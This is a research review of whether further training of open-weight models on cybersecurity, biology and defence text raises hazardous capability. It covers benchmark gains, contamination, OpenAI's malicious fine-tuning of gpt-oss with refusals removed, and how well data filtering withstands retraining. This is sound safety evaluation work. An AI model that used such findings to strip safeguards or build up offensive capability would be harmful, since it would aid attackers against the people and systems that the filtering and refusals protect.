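Willingness to comply with malicious requests is at least partly separate from knowledge in Cisco's models too. Foundation-Sec's chat version refused or safely answered 92% of 400 prompts from HarmBench, a set of malicious requests, which was a higher rate than Meta's model achieved. Adding a separate safety filter in front of the chat version raised the figure to 99%. Weerawardhena and colleagues say they did no dedicated safety training. Like other refusal rates, these figures apply only to the released version.

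### What an attacker could use

The security tests differ a great deal in how close they come to offence. The last column of the table is a rough judgement.

| Test | What the model has to do | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Threat-intelligence questions | Choose among four answers about attack catalogues, security standards and laws such as the GDPR | Slight |
| Weakness mapping | Read the public description of a flaw and name its type | Slight |
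| Severity prediction | Infer from a description how easily someone could exploit a flaw and how much damage would follow | Some, in choosing among known flaws |
| Technique extraction | List the catalogued techniques in a written account of an attack | Slight |
| CyberMetric, SecBench, SecEval | Answer exam questions on security in general | Background knowledge |
| RedSage's offensive-skills questions | Answer multiple-choice questions drawn from hacking tutorials and accounts of penetration tests | Moderate |
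| Vulnerability detection | Decide whether a piece of code contains a flaw | Direct |
| Capture the flag | Break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve a hidden string | Direct |

The cybersecurity models gained most on weakness mapping, which is largely a clerical task for defenders. The model reads a published description of a flaw and chooses the matching category from more than 900, many of which differ only subtly. Companies use these categories to track which kinds of mistakes their programmers keep making. The category adds little to the description for an attacker, who needs to know whether a particular system has the flaw and how to exploit it.

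Part of the gain may come from memorising codes. The model has to answer with an official code number, and these numbers are arbitrary, so a model that understands a flaw but doesn't remember its number scores zero. Training on pages that pair weaknesses with their codes could therefore raise the score a lot without making the model better at analysing flaws.

The threat-intelligence questions drawn from MITRE ATT&CK require some knowledge of how intruders operate, but others in the same test cover data-protection law and the formats that companies use to share warnings. Even the pages about attacks in these catalogues are useful to both attackers and defenders. The ATT&CK page that Kassianik and colleagues reproduce as an example of good training text describes how intruders collect passwords from a running computer and how a defender could detect this. Weerawardhena and colleagues found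 that the popular tests, particularly CTIBench, have far too many questions about application security, and that the tests have too few about cloud systems and day-to-day security operations. An average over such tests therefore gives extra weight to application security, the area in which the specialist models improved.

Only one set of questions in these comparisons, from RedSage's benchmark, is explicitly labeled as offensive. It contains about 10,000 questions that a language model generated from penetration-testing accounts, hacking tutorials and similar pages. Continued pretraining raised Qwen3 8B's score on them from 88.2% to 88.7%, and Foundation-Sec gained 0.9 points over Llama 3.1 8B. If the scores were independent, neither gain would be clearly larger than chance variation. On questions about the tools in Kali Linux, an operating system that penetration testers use, RedSage gained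 half a point and Foundation-Sec lost one.

These gains are small even though RedSage drew its test questions from documents that were also in its pretraining corpus. If those documents contained much that the base model did not know, the gains should have been larger. One explanation is that Qwen3 8B already answered nearly nine in ten questions correctly, leaving little room to improve, and multiple-choice questions written by a language model may be too easy to reveal gaps in its knowledge. The unadapted Qwen3 also scored 4.5 points above Foundation-Sec on this test, so someone seeking offensive knowledge would do better with a newer general model than with the older specialist.

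RedSage also reports results on 240 open-ended questions, with a language model grading the answers. The final chat model's accuracy was seven percentage points higher than Qwen3 8B's. Free-form answers are closer to real use than multiple-choice answers, and the models found questions about security tools hardest. With only 240 questions, however, two independent scores near 60% would have to differ by almost nine points to be distinguishable.

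Vulnerability detection matters more for offence, because both attackers and defenders want to find flaws in code that nobody has examined. The evidence here comes from *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), which compares six leading general models with two specialised ones, rather than specialised models with their own base models. It reports that every general model wrongly flagged 10–50% of sound code when searching individual functions for flaws. If 10 functions in a program of 10,000 are faulty, a false-alarm rate of 10% produces about a thousand false alarms, all of which a defender would have to check by hand. An attacker may mind less, since one real flaw can be enough.

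In the paper's other experiment, models tested running websites, and the general models found only 4–8% of the known flaws. Specialised agents that followed a structured penetration-testing method detected more than 50%, counted by family of flaw. The paper presents this as a case for security-specific foundation models. The result is better evidence for the method, because the agents had a procedure to follow as well as different weights. The general models' low scores also fit poorly with the multi-stage attacks that the AI Security Institute observed from Mythos Preview, which suggests that results depend heavily on the model, the tools and the instructions.

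Cisco fine-tuned Foundation-Sec to extract ATT&CK techniques from written reports on attacks, and says that it outperformed a similarly sized model without security training by over 10%. This is the closest result in the security literature discussed here to the comparison between arms D and B. But Cisco doesn't say how many test items it used or whether it fine-tuned the general model in the same way. The task is also one that analysts do when reading about an attack after it has happened.

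### Tests and training text from the same records

The overlap between security tests and training text described earlier is clearest in weakness mapping. The US National Vulnerability Database attaches a weakness code to many records, so a model whose corpus contains those records with their codes may have trained on the exact answer to a test question. RedSage's hand-picked collection includes records from the database, and Cisco's corpus includes similar pages, although the MediaWiki record that Cisco's team prints as an example has no weakness code.

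Yu and colleagues deliberately trained on benchmark questions. To teach a model reasoning, they had OpenAI's o1-preview answer questions from CTIBench, kept the correct answers with their reasoning, and fine-tuned the model on them. They then tested it on questions for a different exam, the CISSP professional certificate, and report a 10% gain. That is a fair test of their model, but any model trained on this dataset could get an inflated score on CTIBench.

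Weerawardhena and colleagues tested their methods for detecting contamination on Yu's reasoning data. They searched for identical passages, shared strings of words and questions with similar meanings, and had a language model check the last group. The four measures found between 75% and 92% of the weakness-mapping test in the data. Contamination is hard to measure in this field because security texts share so much vocabulary that a program can mistake unrelated questions for matches. By similarity of meaning alone, 28% of the CyberMetric questions seemed to be in Tülu 3, a general fine-tuning set, but the figure fell to 0.6% after the language model checked the matches.

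RedSage's team removed fine-tuning examples that closely resembled its benchmark questions. This does not touch the pretraining text, where the source documents remained.

Records that did not exist when the training text was collected provide a better test. Yang and colleagues built a second weakness-mapping test from 3,000 recent entries, mostly from 2025. Their reasoning model scored 70.4% on it and 75.3% on the original. The 4.9-point gap is larger than chance would produce, so the model may have recalled some of the older answers, though the newer flaws may also be harder to classify. Even if recall explains the whole gap, the model still named the right type for seven in ten unfamiliar flaws. Specialist training evidently taught these models a skill that extends to new cases, though it is mostly useful for defence.

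### No direct test of hacking ability

No published study seems to have compared Foundation-Sec, Primus, RedSage or WhiteRabbitNeo with its base model on WMDP's cyber questions, capture-the-flag exercises or an autonomous attack task. This is the largest gap in the evidence on security models, because those tests measure the hazard most directly.

The developers had understandable reasons for leaving out offensive tests. Kassianik and colleagues excluded CyberSecEval 3, a suite from Meta that includes autonomous offensive operations, because they wanted to measure knowledge in a pretraining-only model. RedSage's team excluded capture-the-flag tests because they are interactive. The people who build such tests have also paid little attention to specialist models. *Cybench* (2024), a widely used set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks in areas such as websites, cryptography and reverse engineering,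 originally compared eight models, all of them general.

Continued pretraining on security articles would probably change these scores very little. Many WMDP cyber questions depend on reading code, and Kassianik and colleagues say they did not design Foundation-Sec for coding. Its chat version scored two points below Meta's on a standard programming test. Capture-the-flag tasks also depend on persistence and tool use, areas where OpenAI saw gpt-oss fail.

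Mayoral-Vilches's survey does list large gains on such tasks, but they come from a different kind of training. One project, Cyber-Zero, took written accounts of solved capture-the-flag exercises, had a language model turn them into step-by-step sessions, and trained a model on 9,464 of those sessions. Scores rose by 13.1 points over the baselines on three sets of exercises. RedSage's corpus also contains written accounts of penetration tests, but as plain text. Such accounts may have to be converted into actions before they can teach a model to act, though nobody has yet compared the two forms using the same base model and source documents.

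Another project used reinforcement learning on 5,000 automatically generated cryptography exercises and started from Llama 3.1 8B, the model on which Foundation-Sec and Primus also rest. The share of exercises that the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 35% to 88%. If the attempts were independent and the exercises equally hard, the chance of success on a single attempt would have risen from about 5% to about 23%:

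1 − (1 − 0.052)⁸ ≈ 0.35 and 1 − (1 − 0.233)⁸ ≈ 0.88

Generated exercises in one narrow area are much easier than a real network, and the training exercises probably resembled the test. But the gain is several times larger than any gain from security text on the tests above, and the developers achieved it without continued pretraining.

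## Continued pretraining compared with fine-tuning alone

Two 2026 studies, one in security and one in defence, give enough figures to separate the effect of continued pretraining from that of fine-tuning. In both, about a third of the total improvement remains when models with and without continued pretraining get the same fine-tuning. This remaining gain is just under five points on each study's own tests, compared with the 1.6 points Jeong and colleagues found in medicine.

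Many developers think continued pretraining and fine-tuning do separate jobs. According to *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on adapting the DeepSeek-V4 models, continued pretraining determines what a model knows and fine-tuning controls how it responds. Experiments with documents that a model can't have read before partly support this, but they also show that plain next-token training teaches facts inefficiently.

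### Memorising a document without learning its facts

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, trained Llama 2 on Wikipedia articles about films from 2023, most of which were too recent to be in its original training data. Before this training, the seven-billion-parameter model correctly answered 9.5% of questions about 256 test films. After training on the articles until it predicted nearly every token with certainty (a perplexity of 1), it still answered only 27.6% correctly. Fine-tuning on questions about other films raised the score to 30.3%. The original model scored 72.2% when it had the article in its input.

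The loss function explains much of this gap. The article on *Oppenheimer* names the film's editor in a sentence that doesn't mention the film. Training on it raises

p(editor's name | the article up to that point)

whereas a user's question depends on

p(editor's name | "Who edited *Oppenheimer*?")

The model can raise the first probability close to one while the second barely changes, because different words come before the name. In a related failure, models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot infer that B is A.

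A model learns a fact more reliably when it trains on many different statements of it. Each new wording puts different words before the answer, so the model has to rely on what the versions have in common. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 117 recent news articles and 468 questions about them. Training Llama 2 on the original articles gave modest gains. Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers added more rewritten versions, up to 40 per article, and rewriting in several styles worked better than repeated paraphrasing.

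The best variant came within a few points of a model that had the right article in its input. Its training data included question-and-answer pairs generated from the articles, which may have resembled the test questions. The variant without these pairs gained less but still did much better than a model trained on the articles alone. Scores on seven general tests tended to fall as the number of training tokens grew. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) also reports that plain continued pretraining fails on small collections, and that varied synthetic text generated from a collection is easier to learn from.

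The number of tokens in a corpus is a poor guide to how much a model will learn from it. A large collection of medical papers states common facts thousands of times in different words, but the base model probably knows most of these already. A detail that appears in a single paper is more likely to be new, but it is also the kind of fact that plain continued pretraining is least likely to teach in a form the model can use.

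### Training on questions and answers

Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs avoids part of this problem because the model practises producing the fact in response to a question, but it may learn to answer only that question. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested this with three OpenAI models and two Google models, all now several generations old, through the companies' paid fine-tuning services. The training questions covered recent news, invented people, changes to medical guidelines and renamed functions in a programming library.

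After 30 passes through the data, the OpenAI models reproduced the answers to the new facts almost perfectly. On reworded questions they averaged 73% for news and 48% for invented people. Questions that required using a fact were harder, such as whether an invented person weighs more than 150 pounds when the model had learned that the person weighs 189. The best model's accuracy on such questions rose by only seven points, and no model clearly improved at comparing two people. When Wu and colleagues changed the date in a news question to a future one, many models still gave the learned answer instead of saying that nobody could know.

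The study's average accuracy on modified questions was 37% for new facts and 19% for facts that replaced something the model already knew. Most of the models did better than these averages suggest, because Google's models failed to learn even the training questions and lowered the averages. The three OpenAI models averaged about 60% on new facts. Results depended heavily on the model. For example, GPT-4o mini scored 98% on reworded news questions, while the larger GPT-4o scored 56%.

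The companies did not disclose their fine-tuning methods, and Wu and colleagues left nearly all settings at their defaults. Wu and colleagues also found that training on plain statements of the facts worked no better than training on questions and answers. The narrow learning probably came from repeating a few dozen facts in a single form rather than from the question format.

### Questions before documents

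Jiang and colleagues suspected that a model absorbs documents better if it first learns how people will ask about them. They reversed the usual order, training Llama 2 first on questions about 1,720 films outside the test set, then on those questions together with the matching articles, and finally on the articles about the test films. Accuracy rose from 30.3% to 48.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model. A slightly simpler version raised the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 46.4% to 62.7%.

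A further test confirmed that the order was responsible. The model scored 38.2% when it trained on each question repeatedly before the matching article, and 27.2% when the article came first. The effect carried over to other subjects, though more weakly. A model that practised on subjects other than film scored 36.9% on the film questions, compared with 45.4% for one that practised on film.

This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that earlier instruction training made a chat model harder to train on raw security text. But Jiang and colleagues used a different kind of instruction training, with questions about similar documents that they kept in the mixture while the model trained on the new documents. A company's chat training covers many unrelated subjects, such as poetry and arithmetic, and a long run on raw text then weakens the model's habit of answering. The form of the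 new text also matters. In *IKnow* (2025), which adapted two small chat models, training tasks written as instructions beat plain next-token training in 19 of 24 comparisons.

### MiST

The most informative comparison in security is *MiST* (Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues, 2026), which applies these lessons to real specialist models. It describes two models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, that the team built at the company Dream from Alibaba's Qwen3. They chose 64.7 million tokens of expert material, little more than 1% of the size of Cisco's corpus, rather than collecting billions of tokens of web pages. The material includes vulnerability records, catalogues of weaknesses and attack techniques, detection rules, threat reports and defensive guidance.

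An open-weight Qwen model rewrote this collection in four ways:

- textbook chapters and professional blog posts, 614.5 million tokens
- paraphrases, 182.4 million
- explanations of severity scores, weakness codes and similar labels, 72.9 million
- short questions and answers, 66.1 million

The resulting text contains about 14 tokens for every token of the original. The same Qwen model graded each text, and Ovadia and colleagues discarded those that scored below 8 out of 10. They acknowledge that a model may miss the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

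They added 39.9 million tokens of general instructions, about 4% of the total, as replay. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) supports this choice with experiments on very small models. After fine-tuning, models that had kept some general text in the mixture did better on both specialist and general text than models that had switched entirely to specialist data.

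Mid-training of the 8-billion-parameter MiST started from the pretraining-only checkpoint of Qwen3 and made two passes through the 976 million tokens. Fine-tuning then used 1.55 billion tokens, of which 352 million were security conversations written from the same expert material. The last stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), used only general examples. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better answer in each pair more likely. The three stages took 57 GPU-hours, not counting the generation of the synthetic text.

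Ovadia and colleagues tested the models on 13 security measures, with separate reasoning modes switched off. After fine-tuning, the smaller model averaged 62.4%, compared with 48.6% for Alibaba's chat version of Qwen3 8B. The larger model averaged 62.9%, compared with 54.6% for Qwen3 32B. Preference training changed these averages by less than a point, to 61.7% and 63.2%. The smaller model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose by about a point.

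The smaller model's 13.8-point gain has several causes. Its baseline is a chat model that Alibaba tuned with its own data, whereas MiST starts from the pretraining-only checkpoint and gets Dream's fine-tuning. The researchers also applied their own fine-tuning to the pretraining-only checkpoint without the mid-training stage. That model, arm B of the four-arm comparison, averaged 57.6%.

| Test | Qwen3 8B, Alibaba's chat version | Dream's fine-tuning, no mid-training | Mid-training, then the same fine-tuning |
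|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-intelligence questions | 58.2% | 74.1% | 78.9% |
| Weakness mapping | 53.5% | 67.0% | 74.1% |
| Technique extraction | 9.4% | 44.5% | 60.2% |
| Known vulnerabilities, true or false | 84.5% | 76.6% | 85.4% |
| Vulnerability detection, in pairs | 2.0% | 2.9% | 14.0% |
| Average of all 13 measures | 48.6% | 57.6% | 62.4% |

Nine of the 13.8 points came without mid-training, which added the other 4.8. Given the test sizes, 4.8 points is about three times the gap expected by chance between independent scores, although the team reports only one training run of each kind. Three of the thirteen measures (technique extraction, paired detection and known vulnerabilities) supplied more than half of the gain from mid-training, and the other ten improved by an average of 2.7 points. On known vulnerabilities, mid-training mostly recovered the performance the model had lost in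 Dream's fine-tuning, leaving it less than a point above Alibaba's version.

Fine-tuning alone did so well partly because it used 352 million tokens of security conversations, over five times as much text as the expert collection they came from. The model without mid-training therefore also learned from that collection, and the 4.8 points measure what a second, larger set of rewrites adds to the first. A hobbyist with a few thousand examples would probably gain much less from fine-tuning alone and might gain more from mid-training.

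Ovadia and colleagues ran the same 13 measures on eight published security models. Only CyberPal 2.0, which has 20 billion parameters, beat the model that Dream had fine-tuned without mid-training, and by less than a point. RedSage's chat model averaged 56.5% and Cisco's 53.5%. RedSage started from the same Qwen3 checkpoint and trained on more than ten times as many tokens of text before fine-tuning. It still scored about a point below the model that Dream had only fine-tuned, a difference that could be due to chance.

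### Rewritten text against raw text

Ovadia and colleagues also trained the pretraining-only checkpoint on about 2.4 billion tokens of raw security text from their expert collection and Primus, more than twice the size of MiST's mid-training corpus. They then applied the same fine-tuning. This model scored higher than Alibaba's chat version but lower than MiST on nearly every test.

The comparison favours rewriting the text over adding more of it, which fits the experiments on films and news articles. It is weaker evidence about whether raw text helps at all, because the paper compares the raw-text model with Alibaba's chat model and MiST, but not with the model that had Dream's fine-tuning and no continued pretraining. That model beat Alibaba's by nine points, so the raw text may have contributed a good deal or hardly anything.

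Removing any one of the four kinds of rewriting lowered the average by 1.4 to 2.8 points. A corpus of paraphrases alone reached 60.3%, the best result for a single kind. This suggests that variety helps, though each reduced corpus was also smaller than the full one.

The starting checkpoint also mattered. MiST scored 62.4% when built from the pretraining-only version of Qwen3 8B and 60.6% when built from Alibaba's chat version. Alibaba had not released a pretraining-only version of the 32-billion-parameter model, so the larger MiST had to start from a chat model. This removes the mismatch between its baseline and its starting point, but no model of that size was trained with fine-tuning alone, so the 8.3-point gain cannot be divided between continued pretraining and fine-tuning.

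Contamination probably explains less of MiST's results than of earlier security models' results. Before the rewriting stage, the team removed the vulnerability records that appear in two of the benchmarks. They produced no multiple-choice questions and deleted any training example that shared thirteen consecutive words with a test item. The whole process removed 3.8% of the examples. It cannot catch paraphrases, which the rewriting stage produces by design, so some of the gain on public catalogues could still come from reworded test material.

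### Other comparisons with matched fine-tuning

*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) is a rare recent study that reports all four arms. The team, from Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems, adapted the same Qwen3 8B checkpoint using public US military doctrine and government documents. Their corpus is small, about 107 million tokens, and they held back the passages they used to write their 973 multiple-choice questions.

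| Arm | *SALUTE*, defence questions | MiST, average of 13 security measures |
|---|---|---|
| A: starting model | 72.0% | 48.6% (Alibaba's chat version) |
| B: fine-tuning only | 80.3% | 57.6% |
| C: continued pretraining only | 78.5% | not reported |
| D: both | 85.1% | 62.4% |
| D − A, the whole gain | 13.1 points | 13.8 points |
| D − B, the gain with fine-tuning matched | 4.8 points | 4.8 points |

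The two 4.8 figures match by coincidence, since the tests have nothing in common. In the defence study, two independent scores must differ by about 3.3 points to be significant at the 95% level, so a difference of 4.8 is larger than chance would usually produce. Continued pretraining raised the score by 6.5 points when it was the only training and by 4.8 when fine-tuning followed. The gains from the two stages therefore overlap a little, which would be expected if the 255,000 fine-tuning examples covered some of the same material as the pretraining documents. Park and colleagues wrote those examples partly from the same doctrine.

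Both results come from tests close to the training sources. A language model generated the defence questions from documents like those in the corpus, and several of the security tests are based on the catalogues that Dream's team rewrote. Continued pretraining should help more on such tests than on ones with broader sources, which may be one reason the medical figure is smaller. Another may be that English medical papers were probably already in the base models' training data.

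Testing models on events after their training data ends avoids the second problem. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) compares versions of two open-weight models trained with and without about six billion tokens of newer text, using identical fine-tuning and preference training. The versions trained on the newer text did consistently better on questions about later events, and a larger set of new text produced a larger gain. The base models' training data could not have included these facts, so the experiment is closer to filtering a subject out of the training data than any of the medical or security comparisons are. But news is easier to learn than specialist science, because many outlets report each event in different words.

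Two other studies found effects in the same direction. In *Read the Docs Before Rewriting* (2025), a seven-billion-parameter model that rewrites search queries improved with either continued pretraining or fine-tuning and did best with both. *Domain Adaptation of Foundation LLMs for e-Commerce* (2025) reports that Gururangan and colleagues found in 2020 that further pretraining improved RoBERTa, an early language model, even when they fine-tuned it for the task afterwards.

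Specialist data may help even more if a model trains on it earlier. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) compares two groups of models, both pretrained on 200 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on specialist data. The first group's pretraining text was all general, while the second group's also included specialist data. After fine-tuning, the second group predicted specialist text better in all three fields tested. In the field least like ordinary web writing, a one-billion-parameter model from the second group outperformed a three-billion-parameter model from the first. The experiment measured prediction loss rather than correct answers. It is more relevant to developers than to people who adapt released models, since few of the latter can change the original training. Developers' choice of pretraining text seems to have effects that later fine-tuning does not fully reproduce.

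### Specialist models as starting points

Someone who wants a model for a particular task can skip continued pretraining if another group has already published a model that went through it. Ovadia and colleagues tested whether such a specialist model also responds better to further training. They fine-tuned MiST and Alibaba's chat models on PrimeVul, a collection of real program functions in which each flawed function has a repaired counterpart. A pair counts as correct only if the model identifies the flawed version as vulnerable and the repaired version as safe.

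Across two model sizes and two prompt styles, the scores of Alibaba's Qwen models changed by between −0.1 and +1.8 points, while MiST's rose by between 4.0 and 7.8. The 32-billion-parameter MiST had the best result, 21.3%, compared with 18.2% for the fine-tuned Qwen of the same size.

All these scores are below the 25% of pairs that someone would get right on average by tossing a coin for each function. A model that calls everything vulnerable scores zero, and one that usually gives both functions the same answer scores only slightly more. Part of MiST's advantage could therefore come from giving different answers to the two functions more often, without understanding the flaw better. The weakness of this evidence matters because vulnerability detection is one of the few tests in these studies with direct use for an attacker.

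A second experiment used reinforcement learning on three tasks with checkable answers: naming the weakness behind a published flaw, predicting its severity rating and naming the weakness in a piece of faulty code. MiST scored higher than Qwen3 8B at every checkpoint, and its behaviour changed less. This is consistent with how reinforcement learning works, since it can only strengthen answers a model already produces. If the trainer samples eight attempts at a task, a model that solves it once in a hundred tries has an 8% chance of at least one success, while a model that solves it once in twenty has a 34% chance. The trainer therefore has a correct answer to reward four times as often with the second model.

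*EvoLM* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models trained on 0 to 50 billion tokens of specialist text. Reinforcement learning helped more as the amount of specialist text grew, and it sometimes left models trained on no specialist text worse than fine-tuning alone had. The gains levelled off between 32 and 42 billion tokens. The starting model had one billion parameters and had been trained on only 160 billion tokens, so adding 32 billion increased its training data by a fifth. Modern open-weight models are trained on trillions of tokens, which may already include enough specialist text for reinforcement learning to work.

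Neither of Dream's experiments includes a Qwen model with the same fine-tuning as MiST but no mid-training, so they cannot show which stage made MiST a better base. The distinction hardly matters to someone choosing a model to download, because the published weights contain the effects of every stage. That person also avoids the hardest part of the work, choosing and rewriting the expert material, and can use the whole budget for the final task.

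A test of the published model alone would miss this advantage. MiST responded safely to 85–90% of requests in a test of willingness to help with attacks, compared with 76% for Qwen3 8B, but those figures apply only to the model as Dream trained it. Ovadia and colleagues acknowledge that better vulnerability analysis may make attacks easier, and say they may release higher-risk versions in stages or restrict access to them.

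## Tests of hazardous biological and cyber capability after deliberate training

Most of the specialist models above were built to help doctors or cyber defenders, and their developers tested them for those uses. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues instead tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

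OpenAI's researchers acted as the well-funded attacker described earlier and used the company's best training methods, so their results are probably close to the most that a group with a seven-figure computing budget could have achieved in 2025 with the same approach. They removed the model's refusals so that the tests would measure everything it could do, including tasks it would normally refuse.

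Of the four arms in the comparison, the study includes arm A and a version of arm B that uses reinforcement learning instead of example answers. It has no arm C or D because nobody continued the model's pretraining.

### Biology

The team trained the model on biology tasks while it used a web browser, because OpenAI had found that browsing raises scores on biological tests considerably. The tasks came from public question sets, OpenAI's own collections and a set aimed at the model's weakest skill, finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The public sets included the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, so a WMDP score for the trained model would not fairly measure its knowledge.

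The largest rise came on a test that asks for long written answers about biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the trained model did better than experts, who score about 20%. This rise mostly reflects the removal of refusals, since the released model may have been able to answer many of the questions. On a test of finding errors in protocols, where refusals were rare, the trained model fell short of the expert baseline of 54%, despite extra training data aimed at that skill.

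OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The trained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge and lower on the other three internal tests. On four outside tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, it scored about the same as o3 on average. It scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, a leading open-weight model at the time, when DeepSeek could browse too.

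Wallace and colleagues conclude that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological ability of open-weight models but would not advance it much. The comparison favours gpt-oss because they did not give the other open models the same training. On a new set of troubleshooting questions about unpublished protocols, gpt-oss beat the other open models by a statistically significant margin both before and after the biology training, which suggests that the training added little specialist skill.

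### Cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, the team used 264 capture-the-flag challenges from school, college and other competitions. The model worked in a terminal with standard security tools, and its browser blocked pages that contained solutions. The team kept professional-level challenges and five simulated networks that require a long series of steps for the final test.

Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, but the change was within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3. On the simulated networks, all the models scored zero unless the researchers gave them hints.

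They then fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's successful attempts, and had it propose several next steps and choose the best one. None of the methods they added raised scores by more than four percentage points. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three quarters of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live network would probably attract attention.

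The browser results and the failures described earlier, such as misjudging time limits, suggest that gpt-oss lacked general skill at long tasks more than the knowledge that more security text might have supplied. The trained model did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. If missing facts had been the main obstacle, web access should have helped more, although the block on solution pages removed some of the most useful material.

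The result is also limited to a model from August 2025, and the training set contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. A model that manages long tasks better might gain more from the same training, because it would fail less often for reasons unrelated to security.

### Did halving the biology data matter?

OpenAI's doubts about continued pretraining rest on a comparison of two finished models. The company had cut several biology datasets by about half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model. The researchers removed both models' refusals in the same way and gave them the same tests. The two scored about the same on biology, on GPQA, a graduate-level science exam, and on AIME, a mathematics competition. Since o4-mini did no better on biology despite its extra biology data, Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might not get "quick wins" from further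 pretraining on biology text.

This is a reasonable use of the models they had, but it is indirect evidence. Halving a dataset affects common and rare facts very differently. Suppose a developer drops half of the documents at random. A fact that appears in k documents disappears completely with probability

(1/2)ᵏ

If half the training documents are removed at random, a fact that appears in ten documents has about a one in a thousand chance of disappearing from the data, compared with one in two for a fact that appears in only one. A model trained on the remaining half would therefore keep nearly all textbook biology but lose many details that only one paper reports. Scores on tests that rely mainly on common knowledge would barely drop.

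The comparison also provides little evidence about the documents OpenAI removed outright. OpenAI reused its hazardous-text filter from GPT-4o, an earlier model, so o4-mini's training text may have gone through it too. If so, neither model trained on the removed documents, and the comparison could not show what they would add.

Two models can also differ in size, design and later training, any of which could offset a loss of biology data. Matching them on general tests reduces this problem, but GPQA includes biology questions, so it doesn't measure general ability fully separately from biology knowledge. A direct test would continue the pretraining of gpt-oss on the missing text and then repeat the biology training. Wallace and colleagues list the lack of such a test as a limitation of their study. Without one, their inference is fairly strong for ordinary biology papers but weak for hazardous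 ones.

### A control model with known training data

*Deep Ignorance* comes closer to a direct test, because O'Brien and colleagues controlled everything their models trained on. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, a control on all the text and the others on text with threat-related biology filtered out. The stronger filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list. This removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, many of them harmless, because the researchers preferred removing too much to removing too little.

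They stopped training the control model when it reached about 50% on the public biology part of WMDP and used the rest of their computing budget on the filtered models. By the earlier calculation, a model with that score knows about a third of the answers if it otherwise guesses at random, but only about 7% if it otherwise picks the longest option. The control therefore started with little specialist biology, so a gain from further training should be easier to see in it than in a leading model. It is also much weaker than the models anyone would adapt today, because it had far less pretraining.

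The group then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of training on the 305 million tokens of biology text described earlier. This largely failed, and the protection from filtering lasted more than ten times as long as protection from methods applied after pretraining. Filtering did not reduce the models' general ability.

This fits OpenAI's expectation that quick gains are unlikely, but the small amount of training text may explain much of the result. The German team fitted a curve to medical exam scores in which a typical model reached 90% of its gain after 3.5 billion tokens. If biology followed the same curve, 305 million tokens would bring only about 18% of the available gain. In the experiments on new films and news articles, plain training on a small collection also taught facts poorly. An attacker with OpenAI's assumed budget could afford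 far more text and could rewrite it in many forms. The filtered models' resistance is therefore good evidence that a low-budget attempt would fail, but weaker evidence that a well-funded one would.

O'Brien and colleagues published the models and their training data, so other researchers could use the control in the full four-arm comparison. They would know exactly which papers the base model had already trained on, which would remove the main doubt about the medical comparisons.

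### High scores leave little room for gains

The obvious test would compare Meditron and BioMistral with their base models on the biology part of WMDP. The comparisons described earlier used medical exams instead. The base models, Llama 2 and the first Mistral model, would suit this test well because they are old enough that further pretraining could add a lot of knowledge.

Newer general models have much less room to improve. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, published in May 2026, tests CWM, a 32-billion-parameter model for writing code, against three other open-weight models. None of the four had reported specialist training in biology or security. The table shows some of their scores, including those on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks about problems in laboratory work, and the share of Cybench's 40 hacking challenges that each model solved at least once in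 ten attempts.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | VCT, text questions | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 70.5% | 27.3% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 69.0% | 25.7% | 25.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 61.4% | 40.7% | 27.5% |
| CWM | 78.1% | 63.6% | 23.8% | 25.0% |
| Human experts | not given | not given | 22.0% | not given |

Llama 4 Maverick got about 173 of the 1,273 biology questions wrong, and some of those 173 may have ambiguous or mistaken answer keys. If continued pretraining removed 13% of its errors, as it did for Mistral 7B in the German study, Maverick's score would rise by 1.8 points. Two independent scores at this level must differ by about 2.7 points before the difference can be distinguished from chance variation, so researchers would probably miss the gain unless they had each model's answer to every question.

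Despite OpenAI's filtering and the halved datasets, gpt-oss matched Maverick on WMDP biology. The filter evidently left in most of the knowledge this test covers, unlike the much broader filter in *Deep Ignorance*. Adding ordinary biology text to gpt-oss would then do little to raise its WMDP score, but WMDP doesn't cover the most hazardous information, which is presumably what OpenAI's filter targeted.

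The models also rank differently depending on the test. Maverick and gpt-oss are level on WMDP biology but 13 points apart on VCT, slightly more than the 11 points that chance could produce. In cybersecurity, Maverick has the highest WMDP score and the lowest Cybench score, while gpt-oss has the lowest WMDP score and the highest Cybench score. The nine-point WMDP gap is too large to be chance, but the Cybench gap is only four challenges and could be. Maverick's greater security knowledge did not make it better at hacking, though gpt-oss spent more effort reasoning before it answered.

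Meta did not train any of these models further before testing them. It assumed a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, whereas OpenAI assumed a skilled team with a large budget. Meta's scores therefore apply to the models as downloaded and don't measure what continued pretraining might add.

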